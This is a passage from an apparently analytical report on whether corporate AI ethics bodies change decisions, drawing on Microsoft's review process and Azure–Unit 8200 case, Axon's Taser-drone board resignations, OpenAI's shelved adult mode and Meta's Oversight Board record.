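Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews, or about nine a week. Over the same period, a more routine pre-release review covered nearly 2,500 products and features that used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), or about 48 a week. A product such as Copilot Cowork can fall into both categories, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

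Microsoft's review load has grown quickly. The company handled almost 150 sensitive-use cases in the eleven months to May 2023, or about three a week. The total since 2019 is just over 1,900, and almost a quarter of them arrived in the latest year. Generative AI reviews have nearly doubled since 2024, when there were about 25 a week.

More than 30% of the latest sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, often in healthcare or finance. Microsoft's staff normally learn what the customer wants to do when they build a custom system, so they have a better chance of noticing a problem than when someone buys a standard service online.

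At this rate, senior experts can't discuss most cases at length. If a panel spent one hour on each of the nine weekly sensitive-use cases, it would need more than a full working day every week, not counting time spent reading documents. The 48 generative AI reviews come to almost ten per working day. So the permanent staff have to settle most cases using precedents and general rules, and save the panel for a few.

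For generative AI, Microsoft has partly automated the first step. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software directs them to the requirements that fit its level of risk. This is sensible because an engineer can reliably say whether a product stores medical records but may not know whether it is ethically sensitive. However, the software can't detect risks that the questions don't cover, and it depends on accurate answers.

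Even an accurate questionnaire will miss some cases. Suppose 100 of the 2,500 products deserved a thorough review and the questionnaire identified 95 of them. The other five would go ahead with light requirements, and the panel would never hear of them. A company could find such mistakes by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the cases rated low-risk. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process but gives few details, so outsiders can't tell how many cases it misses.

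The number of reviews also doesn't show how many of the 450 sensitive projects were changed by reviewers. More reviews could mean that employees have become better at reporting, or only that Microsoft is building more AI products.

A research laboratory usually has fewer products and customers, so its committee has less trouble finding the important cases. The DeepMind committee involved in the release of AlphaFold 2, the protein-prediction system, didn't need a questionnaire to find it because it was one of the laboratory's most famous projects. The committee could concentrate on whether and how to release it, and in 2021 DeepMind published the code and a free database of predicted protein structures. Such a committee is a good model for a few major decisions a year, but the AlphaFold 2 release is weak evidence that a similar one could handle 48 launches a week or track what customers do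 afterwards.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza.

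Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. Its standard terms already prohibited customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

The company had investigated earlier allegations a few months before. That May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own computers or on other companies' clouds. That limit doesn't explain why the review missed the calls, which, according to the reports, were on Microsoft's own servers.

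After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry was using. To protect the customer's privacy, the investigators had not opened any of its files and had relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy rules.

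Within about seven weeks of the reports, Microsoft had found enough evidence in its own business records to act. It seems to have lacked a specific allegation to check against those records until the press supplied one.

Some of Microsoft's staff may have known more than headquarters did. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day in early 2022 to build a separate area within Azure. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files and could easily have guessed the rest. They would have had a commercial reason not to ask, since Microsoft estimated internally in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

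The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the investigation had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026). Microsoft did not mention the departure in its public summary of the inquiry, so it remains unclear whether local managers hid what they knew, failed to understand it, or passed it on to people who did nothing.

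### Which review failed

Sensitive-use review is hard to blame here, because it applies when Microsoft's staff develop or deploy an AI system. Storing audio files doesn't require AI, and a customer that buys a standard translation service and uses it on its own recordings is arguably the one deploying it.

Two other Microsoft processes should have dealt with the risk more directly. One reviewed national security work before the company signed a contract. The other was human rights due diligence, in which a company keeps checking whether its products or customers might contribute to abuses. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* points out that the UN's guiding principles for business recommend stricter checks in conflict zones. An intelligence agency in such a zone that wants a vast amount of storage is an obvious case for stricter checks.

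The available evidence suggests that the contract and human rights checks failed. It is unclear whether the AI review also failed. The services Microsoft disabled included AI services, but the company has not disclosed whether anyone submitted the work for sensitive-use review. If its engineers adapted AI tools for the unit, they should have reported that too.

Microsoft can examine such requests closely. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages and considered the requests individually, approving some and refusing others. It could do this because the requests went beyond the ordinary contract, so someone had to decide on them. Under an ordinary contract, a customer can store more and more data without anyone at Microsoft having to approve it.

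The measures that Microsoft announced in June 2026 mostly concern contracts and human rights, which suggests that the company thinks the problem lay there. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts. It will also review how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries. Such clearances may prevent employees from telling their managers what they know about a customer. Microsoft also promised staff more guidance on acceptable uses and has opened a reporting channel, "Trusted Technology Review", where they can raise concerns anonymously.

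Microsoft's most useful measure is probably its plan to review sensitive work periodically, taking account of new events and changes in the work itself. Nadella met the head of Unit 8200 in 2021, two years before the war in Gaza. Even a careful review then could not have covered everything the unit would do during the war. Microsoft is also reconsidering what should trigger extra human rights checks.

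None of these measures lets Microsoft see what its customers store, which is reasonable because hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud and need the same privacy. Microsoft will therefore still depend on unusual patterns in its business records, employees willing to speak up, and outsiders. An anonymous channel may help, but employees who believe the company ignores complaints have little reason to use it. In August 2025, protesters opposed to Microsoft's Israeli contracts occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

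Some shareholders want better evidence that the checks work. In December 2025, a proposal for Microsoft to publish an assessment of its human rights due diligence failed but received more than 26% of the shareholder vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Its supporters have resubmitted it, and shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026.

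## When a company and its advisers disagree: Axon and OpenAI

A company may dislike its ethics committee's answer even when the case reaches the committee in time. Axon and OpenAI each pressed on with a product idea that most of their own advisers opposed. Axon backed down within four days of announcing its product, and OpenAI did so a few months after its advisers objected. Neither group of advisers had the legal power to stop the plans, so something else must have changed the companies' minds.

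### What advisers can do after a refusal

Members can start by recording their dissent, including how they voted and why. This has almost no downside for them, and executives can't later claim that nobody warned them. But it is unlikely to change the decision if the executives have already heard the arguments and disagree.

Advisers can also appeal to the company's directors, but only if they can reach the directors without going through management. The appeal is less likely to succeed if the chief executive founded the company and the directors trust the founder's judgement.

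Publishing the advice brings in people whom the company finds harder to ignore, such as customers, employees, investors and legislators. Whether members may publish depends largely on the confidentiality agreements they signed. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that Axon's advisers could speak freely about a technology once the company had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before launch, they had to keep what they knew to themselves. Some civil rights advocates declined Axon's invitation to join, partly because of these agreements. Those who joined thought the agreements were worthwhile because Axon's engineers answered their questions candidly.

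Finally, members can resign. Resigning attracts attention because they give up their own influence, but they can only do it once. Afterwards they no longer see products early, and the company can replace them with people less likely to object.

### Axon's promise on face recognition

Axon founded its committee in April 2018. By June 2019 the committee had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. In its first report, published that month, it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on police body cameras. The committee wanted the technology to become far more accurate, and to work equally well for people of different races and genders, before anyone deployed it. It also wanted evidence that face recognition would do some good, and an open, democratic decision in each place that planned to adopt it.

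Axon accepted the advice on the day the report came out, but the two sides described the agreement differently. The committee had asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed to this, given the state of the technology. In a statement quoted by Complex, Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, promised only that Axon would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time". That promise would allow Axon to continue its research and start selling when it thought the technology was ready.

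In another success for the committee, Axon disconnected a feature for gathering evidence from social media after members raised concerns about privacy and faked videos, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The members stayed even though Axon rejected some of their other advice.

### The vote on a limited drone trial

In 2021, Axon told the committee that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. An ordinary Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A mounted Taser might let them stop the person from a safe distance without killing anyone.

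The committee spent more than a year on the idea (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023, *Axon's Project ION*). It decided to consider only this use, which it found the most persuasive, and only as a trial in a few cities. It then designed the safest trial it could. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was allowed. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the police would publish a report on each use.

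Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three of the studies provided much evidence about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, police used force 10% more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns any less. In Las Vegas, officers switched from more serious kinds of force to Tasers, but only in training exercises where nobody was in danger.

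In May 2022, the members voted 8–4 against the trial, even if Axon adopted all their safeguards. The four supporters thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify trying something that might save many lives, since American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The eight opponents took that benefit seriously but doubted that police departments would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many officers fired for misconduct by one agency find work at another. A successful trial in a few well-run departments would have given Axon little evidence of what would happen once it sold the drones widely.

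This disagreement was mostly about the police, and more engineering could not have settled it. The members had specified the safeguards in such detail partly because they thought Axon might go ahead anyway. With Axon's agreement, they began writing a public report explaining both sides.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the committee's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It proposed installing them in schools and other public places, where a remote operator would fly them using the building's cameras. According to Fortune (2022), Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter at the time was "another person with a gun".

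The committee had never evaluated this use. Several members thought it impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone could not get through closed doors. They had also warned Axon for years against constant camera surveillance, which the plan depended on. Axon's announcement mentioned the committee's earlier review and majority vote, according to UAS Vision, but the company told the members about its new plan only shortly before announcing it.

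Under the committee's operating principles, Axon was supposed to involve it at the earliest possible stage of a new product. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the committee, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the committee (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). The members wrote in their resignation letter that they had pleaded with the company, but they did not mention appealing to its directors.

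After the announcement, the committee publicly criticised the plan. Smith rejected the criticism and told the Associated Press that he was going ahead. On Sunday 5 June, committee member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day, Smith paused the project "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their letter the next day.

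Accounts differ on how many members the committee had at the time. The figure of 11 matches its 2019 membership, while the Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13. The resignation letter reports the 8–4 vote, so there were at least 12 members, which rules out 11. The letter doesn't give a total, but its nine signatories later put it at 12 in their detailed report, and this is the figure to use.

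If the committee had 12 members and only eight opposed the trial, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported a limited trial of Taser drones but would not stay after Axon announced a much larger plan without asking the committee. So the members did not resign simply because Axon had rejected the majority's advice.

### Why Axon paused

The resignations were probably the main cause of the pause. The vote, the private pleas and the public criticism had all failed, and Smith was still defending his plan a few days before the pause. He paused it within hours of the first report that most of the committee was leaving.

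According to Gizmodo, the public, privacy advocates and civil liberties groups also criticized Axon, and this backlash grew over the same few days. Smith's own explanation was that the public discussion had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues. The resignations and the wider protest also reinforced each other, because nine experts resigning from Axon's own committee made the protest much harder to dismiss.

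The pause also did Axon little harm, because it had no drone to sell. Police Magazine quoted Smith as saying that the delivery date he had given was "not an actual launch timeline". Resignations might have had less effect on a finished product that customers had already ordered.

### What Axon did next

The pause did not end the project, and by January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public support for armed drones. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots for the police and military. In a report covering 2022 and 2023, Axon said it had not shipped any Taser drones. It still argued that someone should develop them and that it was the best company to do so.

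In September 2022, Axon introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, a new body of academics and community leaders. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council is independent and reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. But The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it, whereas Friedman had come from outside the company. The Markup could not find any public reports by the council or a copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make its members available for interviews. Axon has since posted a year-end report for 2023. The old committee's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, although the Policing Project still publishes them.

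The members who resigned lost their early view of Axon's plans and the company's commitment to consult them. They could still publish, but their confidentiality agreements limited what they could say. Their report on the drone came out in January 2023, more than seven months after they left, and the only product information it included was what Axon had already made public. If Smith had quietly dropped the idea instead of announcing it, they might never have been able to publish their reasoning.

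Axon later returned to face recognition as well. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise people on two watch lists. One list had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other had 724 people wanted for serious crimes, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. About 50 officers took part. The cameras did not alert them to matches. Staff examined the matches later at the station, so an officer could not stop the wrong person because of a false match during the trial.

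Smith called this "early-stage field research" and said that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. The trial is hard to reconcile with the committee's conditions, though it doesn't clearly break his 2019 promise, which covered only sales and only "at this time". Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Edmonton's police sent their privacy assessment to the provincial regulator on the day they announced the trial, so the regulator had no time to review it first. Friedman supported the idea of a trial but said that Axon should publish its test results and that elected legislators should have debated the plan.

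The committee's advice on face recognition therefore seems to have delayed Axon by about six years. The delay mattered because the technology improved in the meantime and fewer people faced the risks of the earlier versions. But by the time Axon was ready to try again, the committee no longer existed and could not check whether the company had met its conditions.

### OpenAI's plan for erotic chats

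OpenAI announced its council of mental health specialists, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on 14 October 2025. The council had held its first session the week before. It started with eight members, but a June 2026 version of OpenAI's announcement lists six, with no explanation for the change.

Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the social network X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The post surprised his staff. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026.

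OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

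The council's worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, and at times this software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the software would treat 12 million minors as adults:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

This is an upper estimate of how many would have seen erotic material, because many of those 12 million would never have asked for it. But there are so many minors that even a much better system, with an error rate of 1%, would still have treated a million of them as adults. OpenAI could have reduced the number further by treating everyone whose age was in doubt as a minor, but then more adults would have had to prove their age, which would have made the product less attractive.

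In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date, but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely and wanted to wait for long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Some people inside the company had discussed cancelling it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

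### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. It had trained its models to avoid erotic text, and its engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably. When they trained the models on sexual content, the models also described illegal acts, which proved hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought its "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to the company's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

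All of these pressures pushed in the same direction as the council's advice, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the council made. The timing suggests its advice was not enough by itself. OpenAI still planned to launch after hearing the objections in January. The project had also missed its original launch date before that briefing. OpenAI was abandoning other consumer products too. In the same week that the Financial Times reported the shelving, OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned.

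OpenAI said it wanted to study emotional attachment, one of the council's main concerns, before making a decision. The council may have given employees and investors a stronger argument, or made OpenAI less willing to defend a launch that its own experts had opposed. But employees had also raised similar concerns, including compulsive use and harm to real relationships, so OpenAI might have given the same explanation without the council.

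The evidence that advisers influenced the company is stronger for Axon, where Smith refused to back down until most of the committee left. For OpenAI, the best evidence would be internal messages showing what executives discussed between January and March.

### A departure without a protest

OpenAI also had an ethics adviser on its own staff. Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, joined in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She had been the company's only dedicated ethicist, and it had not replaced her by mid-August, according to *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»* (Rosner-Uddin and Criddle, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times article.

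OpenAI replied that no single person or team is responsible for ethics there, and that several research teams consider ethical questions as they build models. Bakalar had argued similarly at a conference that an AI company should never rely on one person as its ethical centre. This is sensible up to a point, because an ethicist can't attend every meeting where engineers make an important choice. But if ethics is a small part of many people's jobs, each of them may assume that somebody else will raise the difficult questions.

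Other senior staff left OpenAI at around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Bakalar declined to comment on her departure, and there is no public evidence that she disagreed with OpenAI. The Axon members put pressure on Axon because they left together and explained why. When one employee leaves without explanation, outsiders learn very little and the company has no public criticism to answer.

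### Why companies keep the final decision

Companies have good reasons to keep the final decision. They bear most of the consequences, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show, while an adviser who recommends caution usually loses nothing if that advice turns out to be wrong. Advisers also know only part of the business. A psychologist can judge the risk of emotional dependence better than most executives, but may not know whether the engineers can fix the age checks or what else the company could do with the same staff.

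Caution can also lead to deaths. Axon estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. The company did not share its analysis when The Markup asked, so the figure deserves little weight. But if the true share were even 5%, armed drones could prevent some fifty deaths a year in the United States, provided police used them as intended. Four members of Axon's committee thought the chance of saving lives justified a trial, and an executive could reasonably have agreed with them.

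Altman defended adult mode by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to treat adults as adults. This is a fair objection to letting the council, which nobody elected either, decide what adults may read. But it doesn't address the council's concern about children, because OpenAI could not reliably tell who was an adult.

These arguments justify refusing advice, but not failing to ask for it. Friedman pointed out that Axon was at least a couple of years from a working product, so it could have waited a few weeks for the committee to consider drones in schools. A company can keep the final decision and still promise to consult its advisers before any announcement, to answer them in writing, and to let them publish their advice if it goes ahead. Axon had made the first promise, but when Smith broke it, the members' only way to enforce it was to leave.

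Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", because a company can set ethical advice aside when it conflicts with profit. The committee had tried to build such a backstop into the drone trial. All but one of its members wanted Axon to require police departments to get permission from legislators before flying any armed drones.

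## Judging whether an ethics committee changes anything

The disputes at Axon and OpenAI became public, but most ethics committees give their advice in private, often under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders rarely learn what it changed.

Good advice can also be hard to recognize because it prevents the harm it warned about. Suppose a committee persuades a bank to abandon a lending model that treats women unfairly. The model never refuses anyone a loan, so nobody can point to the harm. An outside observer would see the same result if the bank had dropped the model because it cost too much.

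Companies also choose which cases to describe, and a count of reviews, such as Microsoft's, doesn't show how many projects changed.

### Interviews with ethics staff

Most researchers who study ethics work in companies have interviewed the employees who do it. These employees are usually not committee members, but a committee depends on them to bring it cases and carry out its advice.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers also drew on documents and their own observations, including at meetings of ethics staff.

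Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". If companies generally think this way, ethics staff will have the most influence just after a scandal and may lose it when public attention moves on.

Metcalf and colleagues concluded that three of the industry's older commitments could absorb its commitment to ethics: meritocracy (roughly, trusting the most talented people to know best), technological solutionism (expecting technology to fix social problems) and market fundamentalism (letting the market decide what is worth building). In practice, ethics staff looked for tasks that their company was not yet doing but could do within its existing structure. Testing a product for bias fits this description more easily than asking whether the company should sell it at all.

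Confidentiality limited the research for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers contacted more than 150 people and obtained 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. Many of the others refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

The interviewees described three main obstacles:

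- **Launch dates.** Product managers controlled time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only when a model was nearly ready to launch.
- **Targets.** Companies rewarded teams for results such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by preventing it, and never saw any evidence that strong.
- **Reorganisations.** Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which broke down when the company rearranged its teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

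One interview shows why a low number of reported problems is weak evidence that few exist. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Successful ethics work can also be hard to recognise. One interviewee almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may be a good tactic, but anyone who searched the company's records for the effects of ethics advice would probably miss her work.

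Both studies are small and rely on volunteers. People with complaints may have been more eager to talk, or more afraid to, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, ethics work mostly depended on individual employees who cared about it. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialised jobs and regular procedures. In 2023, one researcher re-interviewed the 26 people she had interviewed in 2020, and they thought the field now took AI ethics more seriously. Some companies had made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets, which partly removes the second obstacle. But training and support from management remained uneven.

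These studies can't show whether the products became less harmful. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. Deng and colleagues also excluded research that did not involve people working in industry, so a study that only compared products before and after a company set up a committee would not have qualified. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer, though they report many continuing problems.

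### The Oversight Board's record

Meta's Oversight Board publishes far more about its work than most ethics committees. It mainly judges posts on Meta's platforms, not how Meta builds AI, but its record shows what outsiders can learn when the board and the company both publish their accounts.

In 2024, people submitted 558,235 appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, and it issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025). Its binding rulings therefore reach very few users directly. Its recommendations on Meta's general rules can affect billions of users, but Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days and doesn't have to adopt them.

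The board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. The table gives its assessment of what had happened to them.

| Status | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta fully implemented it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
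| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

Two recommendations are missing from these figures, perhaps because Meta had not yet replied to them. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* has a separate category for recommendations awaiting a reply.

The board's headline figure is 74%, which counts recommendations that are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. (The first four rows add up to 77%.) Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80%, based on the 326 recommendations the company had answered by the end of 2025. But Meta had provably implemented only 34% of recommendations in full or in part.

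### Why the counts differ

Meta's figures differ from the board's mainly because Meta counts recommendations that it has promised to implement or is still considering, while the board's strictest categories require published proof. The slightly different dates and totals explain little of the gap.

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. It began allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, for example, and said it would stop actively searching for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The board responded with 17 recommendations, including one to remove the word "transgenderism" from Meta's policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its public list, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still gave the same status when it was updated in June 2026.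 Deleting a word is technically easy, so Meta was probably reluctant to do it, but a recommendation with this status still counts towards the company's 80%.

Meta and the board also disagree about when a recommendation is finished. Meta calls one "complete" once it has done whatever it promised in its reply, which may be only part of what the board asked for. The board often sets a specific test. For example, it asked Meta to ensure that the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts, was a suitable replacement for CrowdTangle, an older research tool. The test was a survey in which at least 75% of users said they could reasonably continue or start public-interest research with the library. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described improvements to the database and marked the recommendation complete, but gave no survey result.

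Even the board's count can exaggerate its influence. The headline figure includes work that Meta says it was already doing, which the board can't have caused. Proof that Meta did something also doesn't show that it did so because of the board. The board once asked for figures on account restrictions in each country, and Meta declared this complete by pointing to reports that cover only European Union countries and that EU law requires it to publish anyway.

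Meta and the board both benefit from a high number. Meta wants to look responsive, and the board needs to seem worth its cost because Meta has funded it only through 2027.

A better measure would be how a change affected users, and the board has collected some evidence. At its urging, Meta relaxed a near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The board's data team then found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. We would expect a rise if the ban had been suppressing legitimate speech. However, the team compared two different periods, and events in the Middle East could also have led people to use the word more.

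Meta also began labelling AI-made images, video and audio after the Oversight Board recommended it. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items and clicked for more information on 6 million, or less than 2%. Others may have read the label without clicking. Meta reports that it now notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts for breaking local law (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

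The board has been less successful when opposing a change in Meta's overall direction. In May 2026, Meta refused to create separate rules for AI-generated content, though it partly accepted advice on detecting and labelling it. The board was still criticising Meta's approach that September, as Bell reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026).

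The same month, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The notes let users add context to misleading posts and might replace Meta's professional fact-checkers there. Meta was following part of the board's advice, which was to test the system before expanding it. But the board also warned that notes alone were not an adequate replacement and could lead to real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

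### The charge of ethics washing

People who accuse a company of ethics washing often mean that its committee is only for show. A stronger version of the charge is that the problem is worse when the members are sincere and do good work.

Whether the police should use face recognition is a political question that voters and legislators could decide. Once a company refers it to an ethics committee, the discussion tends to turn to which safeguards the product needs. Legislators see respected experts dealing with the problem and feel less need to act. Some of the best-informed critics join the committee and sign confidentiality agreements. The better the committee's work, the more reassuring the arrangement looks, even if the company still makes every important decision itself.

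*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) similarly suggests that talking about the "ethics" of AI instead of its "politics" lets companies protect their reputations and "narrow the space for real debate and change in AI". Companies also sponsor many of the conferences and research institutes that study AI's effects on society, so they can influence the debate outside their own organizations.

The interviews partly support this. Most of the ethics jobs that Metcalf and colleagues studied arose from outside pressure, so a company may create such jobs partly to relieve that pressure. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described an ethical problem best solved by not using AI at all. A committee that first sees a product shortly before launch is unlikely to recommend that.

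Defenders of weak committees can reply that the alternative is often no committee. A committee gives worried employees a place to take their concerns and an official reason to raise them. Ali and colleagues reject the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge because the staff they interviewed did sometimes change products, although success depended heavily on personal relationships.

Outsiders also gain a standard they can cite. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, anyone could compare its trial with the conditions its former committee had published six years earlier. Journalists can ask Meta why it took a year to consider deleting one word.

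But a channel for complaints is only useful if employees can use it safely. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the ethics work at his company and left because he expected to be the one to tell teams to cancel a launch. He saw no protection if he did.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People who think an ethics committee changes a company's decisions and people who doubt it would usually both expect the committee to meet regularly, publish reports and have most of its advice accepted. Their predictions differ when the advice is expensive to follow or blocks something the chief executive wants. An overall acceptance rate hides this difference because it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a cancelled product. It would be more useful to know how often the company accepts such advice.

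Researchers could also check what happened to employees who raised concerns. The channel probably works if they were promoted about as often as their colleagues, and probably doesn't if most of them soon left. To test the political side of the charge, researchers could check whether the company cites its committee when it lobbies against new laws, and whether legislators use the committee's findings to write them.

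Companies could do much more to measure a committee's effect. They could have each product team record its plans before the review, then compare those plans with what the team launched. This would miss the bad ideas that teams abandoned because they knew a review was coming, but it would be far more informative than a count of reviews. A large company could also introduce the committee in some divisions a year before others and compare the two groups' products.

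On current evidence, the ethics-washing charge fits Meta's biggest policy decisions fairly well, but the board has also obtained many smaller changes that support the defence.

### A checklist for outsiders

Someone judging a particular committee can rarely run such tests, but can usually find out most of what the table lists. The last two rows deserve the most weight, because a company can publish a charter and answer every letter without changing any of its products.

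| What to check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Published charter | Anyone can read the committee's powers and the rules for removing members | Only press releases describe what the committee does |
| Control over its agenda | Members choose their own cases and can call a meeting | Managers decide which projects the members see |
| Access to information | Members have a written right to request documents and question staff | Members depend on presentations by the team that wants to launch |
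| Written company responses | The company answers each recommendation publicly by a fixed date | Recommendations stay "under assessment" for a year or more |
| Decisions changed | Records show what the company planned before the advice and what it did afterwards, including when the change was costly | The company reports only how many reviews it held or how much advice it accepted |
| The first serious conflict | The committee opposed something the company badly wanted and kept its members, powers and money | The company closed the committee, or replaced it with one that an executive leads |

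## Review of research by universities and conferences

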